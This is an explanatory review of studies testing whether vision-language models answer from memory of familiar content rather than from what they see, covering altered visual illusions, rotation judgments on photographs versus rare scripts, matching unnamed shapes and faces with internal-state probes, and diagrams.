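The controls contain no illusion, yet GPT-5 still failed on almost half of the altered ones. It evidently misses many real differences between plain shapes or treats them as too small to count. Its accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and by about half as much on the controls. The 43-point difference is a better estimate of the familiar pattern's effect than the full 87 points, though it assumes that the effects of the pattern and of this weakness simply add together.

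Better perception also raises the multiplier by shrinking its denominator, the fall on the controls. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini had fairly similar falls on the illusions, at 87.27 and 78.27 points, but GPT-5 Mini fell much further on the controls, by 63.07 points. If GPT-5 Mini had fallen only as far as GPT-5 on the controls, its multiplier would be 1.77 instead of 1.24. Most of the gap between their multipliers reflects how well they compare plain shapes, which weakens the claim that capable models rely more on memory.

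For the same reason, a model with poor perception can hardly get a high multiplier. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 65.14 points on the controls. It scored 77.93% on the original illusions, so even a fall to zero would have given it a multiplier of only 1.20.

A value near 1 can occur without any competition between memory and perception. A model that answered "the same" to every image would fall from 100% to 0% on both illusions and controls, which gives a value of exactly 1. Qwen3-VL-32B, at 0.96, comes fairly close to this pattern.

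Low values have at least three different origins in the table:

- Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so badly on the original illusions that it had only 22.41 points to lose.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, but much worse on the altered controls.
- GPT-5 Nano did better on the altered images in both cases.

The formula treats gains and losses alike because it uses absolute values. In a separate test on size illusions, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini (2024) rose from 19.83% on the originals to 66.94% on the altered images, while its accuracy on the controls fell from 94.21% to 53.31%. Its multiplier was 1.15, which is supposed to indicate memory of the familiar answer, but the model usually failed to give that answer on the originals. The four accuracies are much more informative than the multiplier.

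### Two figures examined separately

The results for individual illusions are stronger evidence of memory than the totals, and they span the three groups. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions.

| Model | Müller-Lyer: original | Altered | Altered control | Ebbinghaus: original | Altered | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
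| GPT-5 | 100% | 1% | 55% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 3% | 88% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 1% | 94% | 82% | 29% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 61% | 99% | 0% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 99% | 32% | 100% | 0% | 45% |

GPT-5 identified the circles as unequal 83% of the time when they stood alone, but never when the Ebbinghaus pattern surrounded them. Weak perception cannot explain most of that difference. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved almost the same way, despite an overall multiplier of 1.01. On the Müller-Lyer figure alone, its multiplier would be about 8, compared with about 2 for GPT-5. A model's overall multiplier therefore depends heavily on which illusions the benchmark includes.

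Sun and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as relying on perception first. But on the Ebbinghaus figure, it scored 0% on the originals and 96% on the altered images, which is what a model would get by nearly always answering "different". Its pair accuracy on this figure is zero, as is GPT-5's. Qwen3-VL-235B is the only model in the table that handled both versions of any figure. It did so only for the Müller-Lyer lines, and it did much worse without the arrowheads.

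In another test, the researchers removed the central circles from the Ebbinghaus figure, left the surrounding ones and asked the usual question. GPT-5 gave the familiar answer every time, although there was nothing to compare. The required yes-or-no format gave the model no way to object, but it did not force the familiar answer, since Claude Opus 4.1 and all the Qwen models scored 0% on the same test.

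The results for graded changes are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes grew stronger. A larger real difference should be easier to see, so the strength scale cannot simply measure visibility. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% throughout, which they take as a sign of complete reliance on memory. They also report a constant gap of about 62 points between the two curves, which is impossible if accuracy on the controls drops to 25%.

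### Instructions and visual aids

Sun and colleagues then told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered images but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals. They conclude that the model can see the differences once it stops using memory. But the average of the two scores fell from about 50% to 40%, so the model mostly switched from one answer to the other. Its accuracy on the original controls stayed at 100%, so the instruction did not simply make it answer "different" to everything.

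GPT-5 may have started to describe how the illusion looks to people. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) found that wording affects newer models in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked for the physical fact, such as which line is "actually longer", but 87% to 89% of the time when asked which line looks longer, even after the prompt had stated the truth.

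Alignment marks and grids drawn over the size illusions did not help the models discriminate either. They raised accuracy on the originals and lowered it on the altered images for 13 of the 15 models, and did the opposite for the other two.

### Controls that are familiar too

Part of a famous figure may trigger the familiar answer, even in a control. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on altered illusions in which the apparent difference was real, and on simplified controls. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini mistook most of the altered images for genuine illusions, and each described some of the controls as illusions too. If the same happened in VI-Probe, memory also caused some of the errors on its controls, and the multiplier understates the role of memory.

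Watanabe's study includes an example from October 2026 that uses the Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs suggest a triangle that is not there. When the notches face outward, people see no triangle, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still reported one at least 90% of the time.

### Later models

Two entries to the DataCV Challenge (2026), a competition that used VI-Probe-type illusions and allowed no model training, show that the problem persisted in early 2026. In one, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that Gemini Flash models without tools were almost always right on original images and well below chance on altered ones. They attribute this to training data in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is a genuine one. When they let the model draw a straight reference line beside a curved one, it usually placed the line well but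 still often answered that the curved line was straight. They give no count of these errors.

In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved Claude Opus 4.6's results by editing the images first. For the Ebbinghaus figure, their program isolated the two central circles and laid one over the other, so that a difference in size appeared as a ring. With this editing, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers, the model scored 98.57% on original images and 82.38% on altered ones. Without these aids, it scored 62.75% on a small sample. The editing both removes the familiar pattern and makes the difference easier to see, so the gain does not show whether the model had been misled by the pattern or had trouble seeing the difference.

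By October 2026, difficulty with plain shapes had become a less likely explanation for some models. Watanabe included real differences of 10% in some control images, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the larger side at least 99% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 77% of the time without extended reasoning and 100% with it. But no image combined a real difference with the full illusion pattern, the combination on which GPT-5 had failed, so these results do not show whether the newer models would notice a real difference in such an image.

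## The same rotation question on photographs, sketches and rare scripts

The altered animals and illusions test whether a model gives a familiar answer when that answer is wrong. An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change only how familiar the content is. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* does this by showing models two images at a time and asking, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" A model that answers by comparing shapes should do about as well on rare characters as on photographs of dogs.

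### Images and pairs

The images come from four datasets, which Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *SERGE (SEmantic Richness & Geometric Evaluation)*, released together:

- PACS: 800 pictures of dogs, elephants, giraffes, horses, people, guitars and houses, divided equally among photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- Times New Roman: the 52 capital and small letters of the English alphabet, in print.
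- Handwritten English: one handwritten example of each of those letters.
- Omniglot: one handwritten example of each of 1,623 characters from 50 scripts. Some of the scripts are in wide use, such as Greek and Korean. Others are rare, such as Glagolitic, or fictional, such as Tolkien's Tengwar.

A positive pair is an image and a rotated copy of it, so the correct answer is "yes". In a negative pair, the rotated copy is of a different image, so the correct answer is "no". The researchers rotated the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. They rotated the PACS pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees because other angles leave blank corners.

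They tested two other transformations. In the scale test, they shrank the second image to between 10% and 90% of its original size and asked whether both images showed the same character. In the identity test, they left the images unchanged.

Nine people judged 60 rotation pairs from five scripts, including Armenian and Malayalam, and made no mistakes. They took an average of 2.3 seconds on Times New Roman and 2.9 seconds on Malayalam.

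### What the accuracy figures hide

The main tests covered six models from 2025. These are their accuracies on the rotation question.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.50% | 92.25% | 74.25% | 67.84% | 75.55% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.67% | 86.50% | 89.32% | 68.27% | 76.90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.67% | 57.25% | 52.67% | 62.50% | 54.17% |
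| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.58% | 52.83% | 65.81% | 55.98% | 56.64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.42% | 52.25% | 51.07% | 50.85% | 50.72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.25% | 50.42% | 50.11% | 50.00% | 51.01% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, in the last row, answered "no" to almost everything, though its accuracy alone could suggest that it guesses at random and treats all content alike. Recall and specificity show this. Recall is the share of positive pairs to which a model answers "yes", and specificity is the share of negative pairs to which it answers "no". With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. A model that always answers "no" therefore has a recall of 0%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 0.50% and a specificity of 100%.

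Some models have the opposite bias and accept most pairs. InternVL3.5-8B, another open model from 2025, had an accuracy of 58.01% on Times New Roman. It accepted every rotated letter but rejected only 16.03% of the negative pairs.

When specificity stays near 100%, accuracy falls only half as much as recall. GPT-5.2's recall fell by 14 points from photographs to sketches, from 99.00% to 84.83%, while its accuracy fell by about 7.

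### Photographs and characters at the same angles

The first table uses different rotation angles for photographs and characters, which could account for some of the differences between them. The researchers therefore also rotated the PACS pictures by 10 to 90 degrees, the range used throughout the next table. Rotation leaves white corners, but these appear in both positive and negative pairs, so a model can't use them to tell the two apart.

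| Content | GPT-5.2 recall | GPT-5.2 specificity | Gemini-2.5-Pro recall | Gemini-2.5-Pro specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Sketches | 91.6% | 99.6% | 80.7% | 99.9% |
| Times New Roman | 53.4% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| Handwritten English | 39.1% | 96.6% | 37.0% | 99.6% |
| Omniglot | 70.2% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy at these angles was 94.70% on photographs, 90.30% on sketches and 76.90% on Omniglot. The gap between pictures and characters remains, so the choice of angles does not explain it.

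Color and texture could also explain the difference. A photograph keeps its colors and textures when rotated, so a model can match it to its copy without comparing shapes. An Omniglot character is black strokes on white, so the model has little to compare except shape. The comparison lacks a matched control, such as photographs of unfamiliar but equally colorful things.

The negative pairs also make the task easier than it sounds, because a model only has to tell a picture from a different picture and never has to work out how far either one has turned. Tests that do require this give much lower scores, even on photographs. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose which of four orientations a photograph was in. GPT-5 recognized all the upright photographs, but only 41% of those turned by 90 degrees and 59% of those turned by 270. The figures for Gemini-2.5-Pro were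 50% and 40%, and people scored at least 97% at every angle.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, shows a similar contrast with objects on a turntable. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that it was 97.9% accurate at telling whether an object had turned, but 53.1% accurate at classing the turn as small, medium or large. Guessing would score 33.3% on that second task, and people scored 88.9%. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with text. Six open models each read at least 93% of short strings correctly both before and after a half turn, but when shown only the original, none predicted the rotated reading more than 6.14% of the time.

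### Recognizing the object is not enough

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* concludes that models use recognition as a shortcut. As evidence, it reports that all six models named at least 94.5% of the objects in every style of PACS picture, while most did far worse on rotation.

The weaker models' results do not fit that conclusion well. Qwen3-VL-8B named the object in every photograph. If it had answered "yes" because both pictures showed a dog, its recall would have been high, but it accepted almost none of the rotated copies.

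GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did not rely on the kind of object alone either. If the negative pairs were random, about one in seven would show two things of the same kind, such as two horses. A model that judged only by kind would accept those pairs and have a specificity of about 86%, but both models scored 100% on the photographs in the main test. They must have matched the particular pictures, perhaps using color and texture.

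### Model size, wording and examples

Larger models did better, mainly on photographs. Recall on photographs rose from 18.83% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7 billion parameters) to 55.33% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but recall on sketches rose only from 4.50% to 14.50%. On Omniglot, even Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall of only 18.46%.

Some of the low recall came from the wording of the question. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to choose between the statement that the images show the same character, with one rotated, and the statement that they show different characters. Its accuracy on Times New Roman rose from 52.56% to 90.49%, with no false positives. The model could evidently tell rotated printed letters from different ones, although it had seemed almost unable to when asked the original question.

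The new wording helped less on unfamiliar characters. Accuracy was 76.60% on handwritten English and 65.30% on Omniglot, where specificity fell to 39.11%. Accuracy across the three datasets declined in the order expected if the model relies on familiarity, a pattern that did not appear with the original wording. This may be because the new statements ask about the same *character*, so a model can answer by identifying the letters if they are familiar. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy changed by less than 4 points on each of the three datasets.

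GPT-5.2 detected far more rotations when the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, one positive pair and one negative, using characters from scripts other than the one under test. On Malayalam, its recall rose from 34.04% to 85.11%, while specificity fell from 93.62% to 91.49%. On Braille, recall rose from 7.69% to 73.08% and specificity fell from 100% to 92.31%. Two examples from other scripts cannot have made Malayalam or Braille familiar, so most of GPT-5.2's missed rotations in those scripts must have had another cause, such as uncertainty about what counts as a rotated version.

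Qwen3-VL-30B's recall on Malayalam rose even more, from 2.13% to 72.34%, but its specificity fell from 100% to 78.72%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recall rose by 45 points and its specificity fell by 32, so it was mostly just answering "yes" more often. Gemini-2.5-Pro's recall fell slightly. The researchers also tried a grid showing example characters at four angles, an idea from RotBench. The grid raised Qwen3-VL-30B's recall on Malayalam to 87.23% but cut its specificity to 23.40%, leaving its accuracy at about 55%.

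### Common and rare scripts

Handwritten English and Omniglot both consist of handwritten strokes, so comparing them tests familiarity better than comparing photographs with characters. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models know rare scripts much less well. It had models transcribe text in 158 scripts and measured the share of sentences with at most 5% of characters wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 2026, scored 95.3% in the Latin script, 82.7% across nine other well-represented scripts and 7.7% across the remaining 148. Models often answered in a better-known script, such as Devanagari when the image showed Gujarati.

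Unlike transcription, comparing two shapes should not require knowledge of the script. The table shows the familiarity gap in SERGE, defined here as accuracy on handwritten English minus accuracy on Omniglot.

| Model | Scale: English | Scale: Omniglot | Gap | Rotation: English | Rotation: Omniglot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.07% | 79.72% | 18.4 | 67.84% | 75.55% | −7.7 |
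| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.63% | 82.56% | 14.1 | 68.27% | 76.90% | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.36% | 74.21% | 21.2 | 62.50% | 54.17% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 97.59% | 77.04% | 20.6 | 55.98% | 56.64% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.77% | 77.40% | 19.4 | 50.85% | 50.72% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.59% | 76.05% | 21.5 | 50.00% | 51.01% | −1.0 |

On the scale test, all six models have a large gap in the expected direction. Inability to see the strokes is an unlikely explanation, because five of the six got at least 96% of the Omniglot pairs right when neither image had been shrunk. More intricate characters were also not much harder for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across scripts, its accuracy had a correlation of only −0.18 with intricacy, measured as the square of a character's perimeter divided by its area. The model recognized 70.83% of the shrunken copies in Greek and 3.85% in Braille. Braille is an extreme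 case, since its characters differ only in the arrangement of dots, which may suffer more from shrinking.

The rotation results do not show the same pattern. The two strongest models did worse on English handwriting than on Omniglot. GPT-5.2 was about equally accurate on Times New Roman and Omniglot, but it answered "yes" more often to Omniglot pairs, whether or not that was correct. Molmo2-8B, an open model, did worst of all on Times New Roman, at 51.60%, and scored 69.09% on Omniglot.

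Differences among the rarer scripts are no clearer. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* gives Grantha, a historical Indian script, as an example of unfamiliarity leading to poor results, but also places it in the top tier for rotation. Without worked examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro had higher recall on bottom-tier Braille (50.00%) than on top-tier Malayalam (38.30%).

These results do not fit the idea that familiar content is always easier, but they are not strong evidence that familiarity makes rotation harder. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 95% confidence interval on handwritten English is 65.49% to 71.26%, well below its Omniglot score. But the test uses only 52 handwritten letters, each at nine angles, so a few awkward letters could lower the score considerably, and the interval does not seem to account for this. The two sets of handwriting also come from different collections.

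Rotation may also remove much of the advantage of familiar letters, because training data contains countless upright Rs but probably few that lean at 60 degrees. By contrast, a shrunken R still looks like an ordinary R.

### Training on plain descriptions

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's poor rotation scores do not seem to come from its image encoder. A simple classifier, trained on the encoder's output for an Omniglot character and its rotated copy, identified which of nine angles separated them 83.3% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The full model accepted only 1.98% of such pairs as rotated copies.

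They then trained the language model part on 3,729 PACS sketches with descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog", leaving the encoder unchanged. None of the training examples mentioned rotation. On 200 other sketches, recall on the rotation question rose from 12.72% to 81.50%, and specificity stayed at 100%.

This is the study's most direct evidence that experience with a kind of content can improve rotation judgments about it. But the researchers did not train a comparison model on unrelated images, so the gain could come from greater familiarity with sketches, from practice at naming what they show, or from a general change in how likely the model is to answer "yes".

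## Matching shapes, faces and object parts with and without names

Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged rotated sketches better after training on describing sketches in words. *VLMs Need Words* proposed in April 2026 that words also explain why models match visually familiar things easily. On this account, a model has names for familiar things and can compare the names instead of the pictures. When it has no name for a thing, it still relies on words, but its descriptions are too vague or inaccurate to tell similar things apart.

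### A matching task with four options

The model receives two images. The label "REF" marks an item in one image, and the letters A to D mark four candidates in the other. The model has to choose the candidate that matches, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers used three kinds of content, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar version:

- Object parts: The photographs come from SPair-71k, a dataset that marks the same points on different examples of an object, such as two bicycles. The researchers sorted the points by hand into those with a common name, such as a pedal (11,362 questions), and those without one, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame (11,792 questions).
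- Shapes: The familiar shapes are ten common ones, such as stars and circles. The unfamiliar ones are squiggles, which a program draws by running a smooth curve through random points.
- Faces: The familiar faces belong to celebrities and the unfamiliar ones to people who do not exist. All are East Asian men, so a model can't match them by sex or ethnicity. An image generator made four new pictures of each person, real or invented.

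The tests covered small and medium-sized open models from 2025. In one condition, the researchers started the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", which forced it to choose at once. In the other, they asked it to think step by step. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the last column showing how often a simple comparison of the model's internal states found the right match.

| Content | Immediate answer | Step by step | Internal states |
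|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Invented faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

Reasoning helped with object parts, especially named ones, but lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points. The written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, suggests why. In one example, it identified the marked point as an aircraft's nose cone and correctly picked the nose cone from the options. Given a squiggle, it described a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, then matched that roof to a wrong option.

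Other work has found similar harm from putting images into words. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested 17 models on 13 datasets and found that step-by-step reasoning consistently lowered spatial accuracy because the models invented visual details. In their review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) note a similar effect in people, who recognize a face less well after describing it in words.

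The face results fit the naming account less well. If models match celebrities by name, writing the names out should help, but doing so raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by only 1.3 points and lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's by 17.9. One possible reason is that a celebrity counted as known if the model named him in at least one of his four pictures, so the model may often have had no name to compare.

### Finding the match in the model's internal states

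The last column of the table comes from representation probing, which bypasses the model's answer. As a vision-language model processes an image, each layer of its language model computes a new list of numbers for every visual token. The probe compares these lists as follows:

1. It takes a square of 30 by 30 pixels around the REF point and around each of the four options, and collects the visual tokens that cover each square.
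2. For each REF token, it finds the most similar token in an option's square. The sum of these similarities is the option's score: S(X) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(rᵢ, xⱼ), where the rᵢ are the REF tokens and the xⱼ are the tokens of option X.
3. It chooses the option with the highest score.

The researchers did this at every layer and reported the layer with the highest accuracy. The probe is not trained, so it cannot have learned the task from examples.

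On the squiggles, the probe chose correctly 86.1% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states therefore contained enough information to match most of the squiggles, although its own answers were right only 57.1% of the time at best. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it receives the positions of the five squares while the model has to find the labels itself, and because choosing the best layer after the fact raises the probe's score. But the model also had to find the labels when the shapes were common, and it was almost always right in those cases.

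*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that models do much worse than a direct readout of their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The information is also still present after the encoder, inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) found that matching on SPair-71k was 36.9% accurate using the visual tokens that entered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's language model, and 46.1% using the language model's best internal states.

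A probe can still succeed by using an irrelevant cue, or miss information that the model has encoded. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, allowed for both kinds of error when they studied questions about the color, material and shape of objects in photographs. They estimated that the model had encoded the evidence it needed in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The photographs were ordinary, so models also fail to use what they encode when the content is familiar.

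### Whether unnamed things are also harder to see

Squiggles resemble one another more than stars resemble circles, so they may be harder to tell apart. The probe's accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B also fell, from 100% on common shapes to 86.1% on squiggles, which supports this objection. But if harder images were the whole explanation, the accuracy of the model's answers should fall by about as much as the probe's. The next table gives the familiarity gap, in points, for the largest model tested in each family.

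| Model and content | Immediate answer | Step by step | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shapes | 42.6 | 62.2 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shapes | 32.5 | 48.9 | 9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, shapes | 22.5 | 59.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, object parts | 13.5 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, object parts | 3.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, object parts | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, faces | 18.2 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
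| Gemma 3 12B, faces | 13.9 | 14.4 | 9.7 |

On shapes, the models' answer accuracy fell far more than the probe's accuracy did. InternVL3.5-14B is the clearest case. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 90.9% on common shapes to 31.4% on squiggles. Harder images cannot explain that drop, because the probe did slightly better on squiggles (90.4%) than on common shapes (89.5%).

The objection is much stronger for faces. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for Qwen3-VL-8B's immediate answers and for the probe, so the invented faces may just be harder to match. The way the researchers made the pictures could have contributed, because the generator worked from one example image per person, but its training data may also have included the celebrities, helping it draw them more consistently.

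However, the probe's accuracy reflects more than visual difficulty. If the internal states for two pictures of Jackie Chan both contain something like his name, the probe will score them as similar for that reason. The lack of a name may therefore lower the probe's accuracy as well as the model's. Consistent with this, the probe became more accurate on the same squiggles after the researchers taught models names for them.

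### Words in the internal states

The researchers used the Logit Lens to look for names inside the models. A language model multiplies its last layer's state by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies the same matrix to the states of earlier layers and shows which token scores highest. It also works on visual tokens, which *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) called surprising because models learn to predict the next word, not to label parts of an image.

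In Gemma 3 12B, a visual token from a picture of a star gave unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30. It then gave words such as "triangle" and "pointed", followed by "star" at about layer 34 and "five" later. A token from a picture of the singer Jungkook gave his name and then "BTS", his group. A token from a picture of a squiggle gave "legs".

The researchers also measured how much the words for different items overlap. If A and B are the sets of top-scoring tokens for two items, their Jaccard distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. For example, {star, pointed, five} and {circle, round, pointed} share one of their five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. From layer 4 onward in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the average distance was greater between common shapes than between squiggles, and greater between celebrities than between invented faces.

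The distance shows only that the words differ, not that they are appropriate, since two sets of random words would also be far apart. The difference at layer 4 of Gemma 3 12B is very unlikely to reflect names, because recognizable words appear in that model only after about layer 30. The later layers are therefore the relevant ones. The Logit Lens also misses a good deal in early layers. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared visual tokens with words in the context of whole sentences and could interpret 68% of them, against 24% with the Logit Lens.

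Finding a name in a model's internal states does not prove that the model uses it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of text and found that the model took in 81% of the image information it used for its answer before the Logit Lens could detect the words. The names may therefore be partly a by-product of recognition, but the timing is uncertain because the Logit Lens works poorly in early layers.

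There is better evidence that models use words once they are written out. Shi selected questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly transcribe the answer from the image. The model answered 66.4% of them correctly from its own transcript, but only 55.7% from the image. When the evidence in a document was purely pictorial, transcribing the page lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given color. Cutting off the model's access to the image while it answered did not lower accuracy if the prompt listed every object's color, but it did if the list left the colors out.

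### Teaching names for squiggles

If the lack of a name causes the errors, teaching names should reduce them. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name ten squiggles, using tasks such as "What is this shape called?" Every training task used a single image with at most two shapes, so the models never practiced matching shapes across images.

One set of names was ordinary nouns such as "anchor", another was human names such as "Mary", and another was random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The table shows the accuracy of immediate answers on the original matching task.

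| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless strings more than doubled both models' accuracy. After learning the nouns, Qwen3-VL-2B reasoned that REF and option D were both stacks of bricks. It described the squiggle as "a rectangular block with a roof", a description that came from the name, not the image.

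The training also gave the models practice at telling these squiggles apart, and the rise in probing accuracy suggests that this changed how the models represented them. Some of the gain may come from that practice rather than from matching names. A useful comparison would be a model that learned to sort the same squiggles without naming them.

Matching by name is also limited because two different things can have the same name. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave new objects made-up names in the prompt. The five models it tested could learn these names, but kept using them for heavily altered objects that people no longer accepted as the same thing.

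### Training on the matching task itself

The other training experiment used no names. The researchers trained the original versions of the same two models on 1,000 image pairs from the squiggle task, then tested them on new squiggles, mazes, and the faces and object parts. The number of random points controls how intricate a squiggle is, and grid size does the same for a maze. All scores are for immediate answers.

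| Test content | Qwen3-VL-2B before | After | Gemma 3 4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, 30 points (as in training) | 28.8% | 98.7% | 31.9% | 98.7% |
| New squiggles, 100 points | 28.7% | 61.4% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| Mazes, grid size 5 | 28.6% | 90.5% | 31.9% | 99.3% |
| Mazes, grid size 10 | 24.0% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Celebrities | 77.1% | 89.8% | 49.8% | 60.8% |
| Invented faces | 41.1% | 60.4% | 32.4% | 38.8% |
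| Named parts | 36.6% | 52.3% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| Unnamed parts | 32.4% | 38.1% | 25.7% | 27.8% |

The models matched most of the new squiggles and mazes despite having no names for them. Logit Lens results support the view that the models were no longer relying on words. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the Jaccard distance between squiggles was lower than after the model had learned ordinary nouns, but its accuracy was higher (98.7% against 86.0%).

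This is good evidence that the models fail on shapes because of a learned habit, not a fixed limit. If their design prevented them from comparing unnamed shapes, 1,000 examples could not have brought them close to 99%. *Hidden in plain sight* also supports this, since training the language model part improved performance on visual tasks more than training the encoder or the connection between them. *VLMs Need Words* attributes the habit to standard training on captions and instructions, which rewards naming things. That is plausible, but testing it would require training comparable models from scratch on different data.

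The improvement on faces and object parts is less impressive than it looks. Qwen3-VL-2B gained 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 on unnamed ones, so its familiarity gap grew from 4.2 to 14.2 points. Better visual comparison should have helped at least as much with the unnamed parts. Before the training, the model already scored 57.4% on named parts and 42.2% on unnamed ones when it reasoned step by step. Both scores were higher than those of its immediate answers after the training. The training may have mainly helped the model give immediate answers that it could already reach by reasoning. That cannot explain the gain on squiggles, where reasoning had scored only 27.3%.

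Some newer models may have less trouble using what they see without first putting it into words. In October 2026, Shi ran the transcript comparison on two of them with 90 questions. GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points higher from its transcript than from the image, and Gemini 4 scored no higher from its transcript. But those images contained text, which a model can recite while it reasons, so the results may not apply to squiggles, which have no text to recite.

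## Diagrams with familiar and unfamiliar content

Most diagrams label their parts, so a model doesn't have to name them itself, as it had to with squiggles. It still has to work out how the parts relate, usually by following arrows. Familiar names can make that step unnecessary, because anyone who sees "shrew" and "owl" in a food web can guess which eats the other. An evaluator can test for this guessing by keeping the layout and changing the names or the arrows.

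### Questions about things and questions about relations

*Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) tests nine models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of diagrams. For the synthetic set, a program picked two to nine things at random from a list of 377 and drew arrows between random pairs, so an arrow might run from a penguin to a sandwich. The real set contains 1,001 science illustrations from two public datasets. Almost half are food chains and food webs, and the rest include life cycles, circuits and orbits.

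Every question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Each question is about either the things in the diagram or the relations between them. Recognition questions ask which thing or relation is present, and counting questions ask how many there are. Questions about the real diagrams come in two versions, one that needs no knowledge of the subject, such as "Which entity is connected to Shrew?", and one that does need it, such as "Which is the predator of Shrew?"

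| Diagrams and questions | Nine models: recognition | Nine models: counting | GPT-4o: recognition | GPT-4o: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, things shown as words | 87.5% | 81.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic, things shown as icons | 77.5% | 71.4% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Synthetic, relative positions | 67.0% | 40.9% | 77.3% | 55.3% |
| Synthetic, random arrows | 58.9% | 52.6% | 76.6% | 70.2% |
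| Synthetic, arrows between related things | 70.9% | 53.3% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
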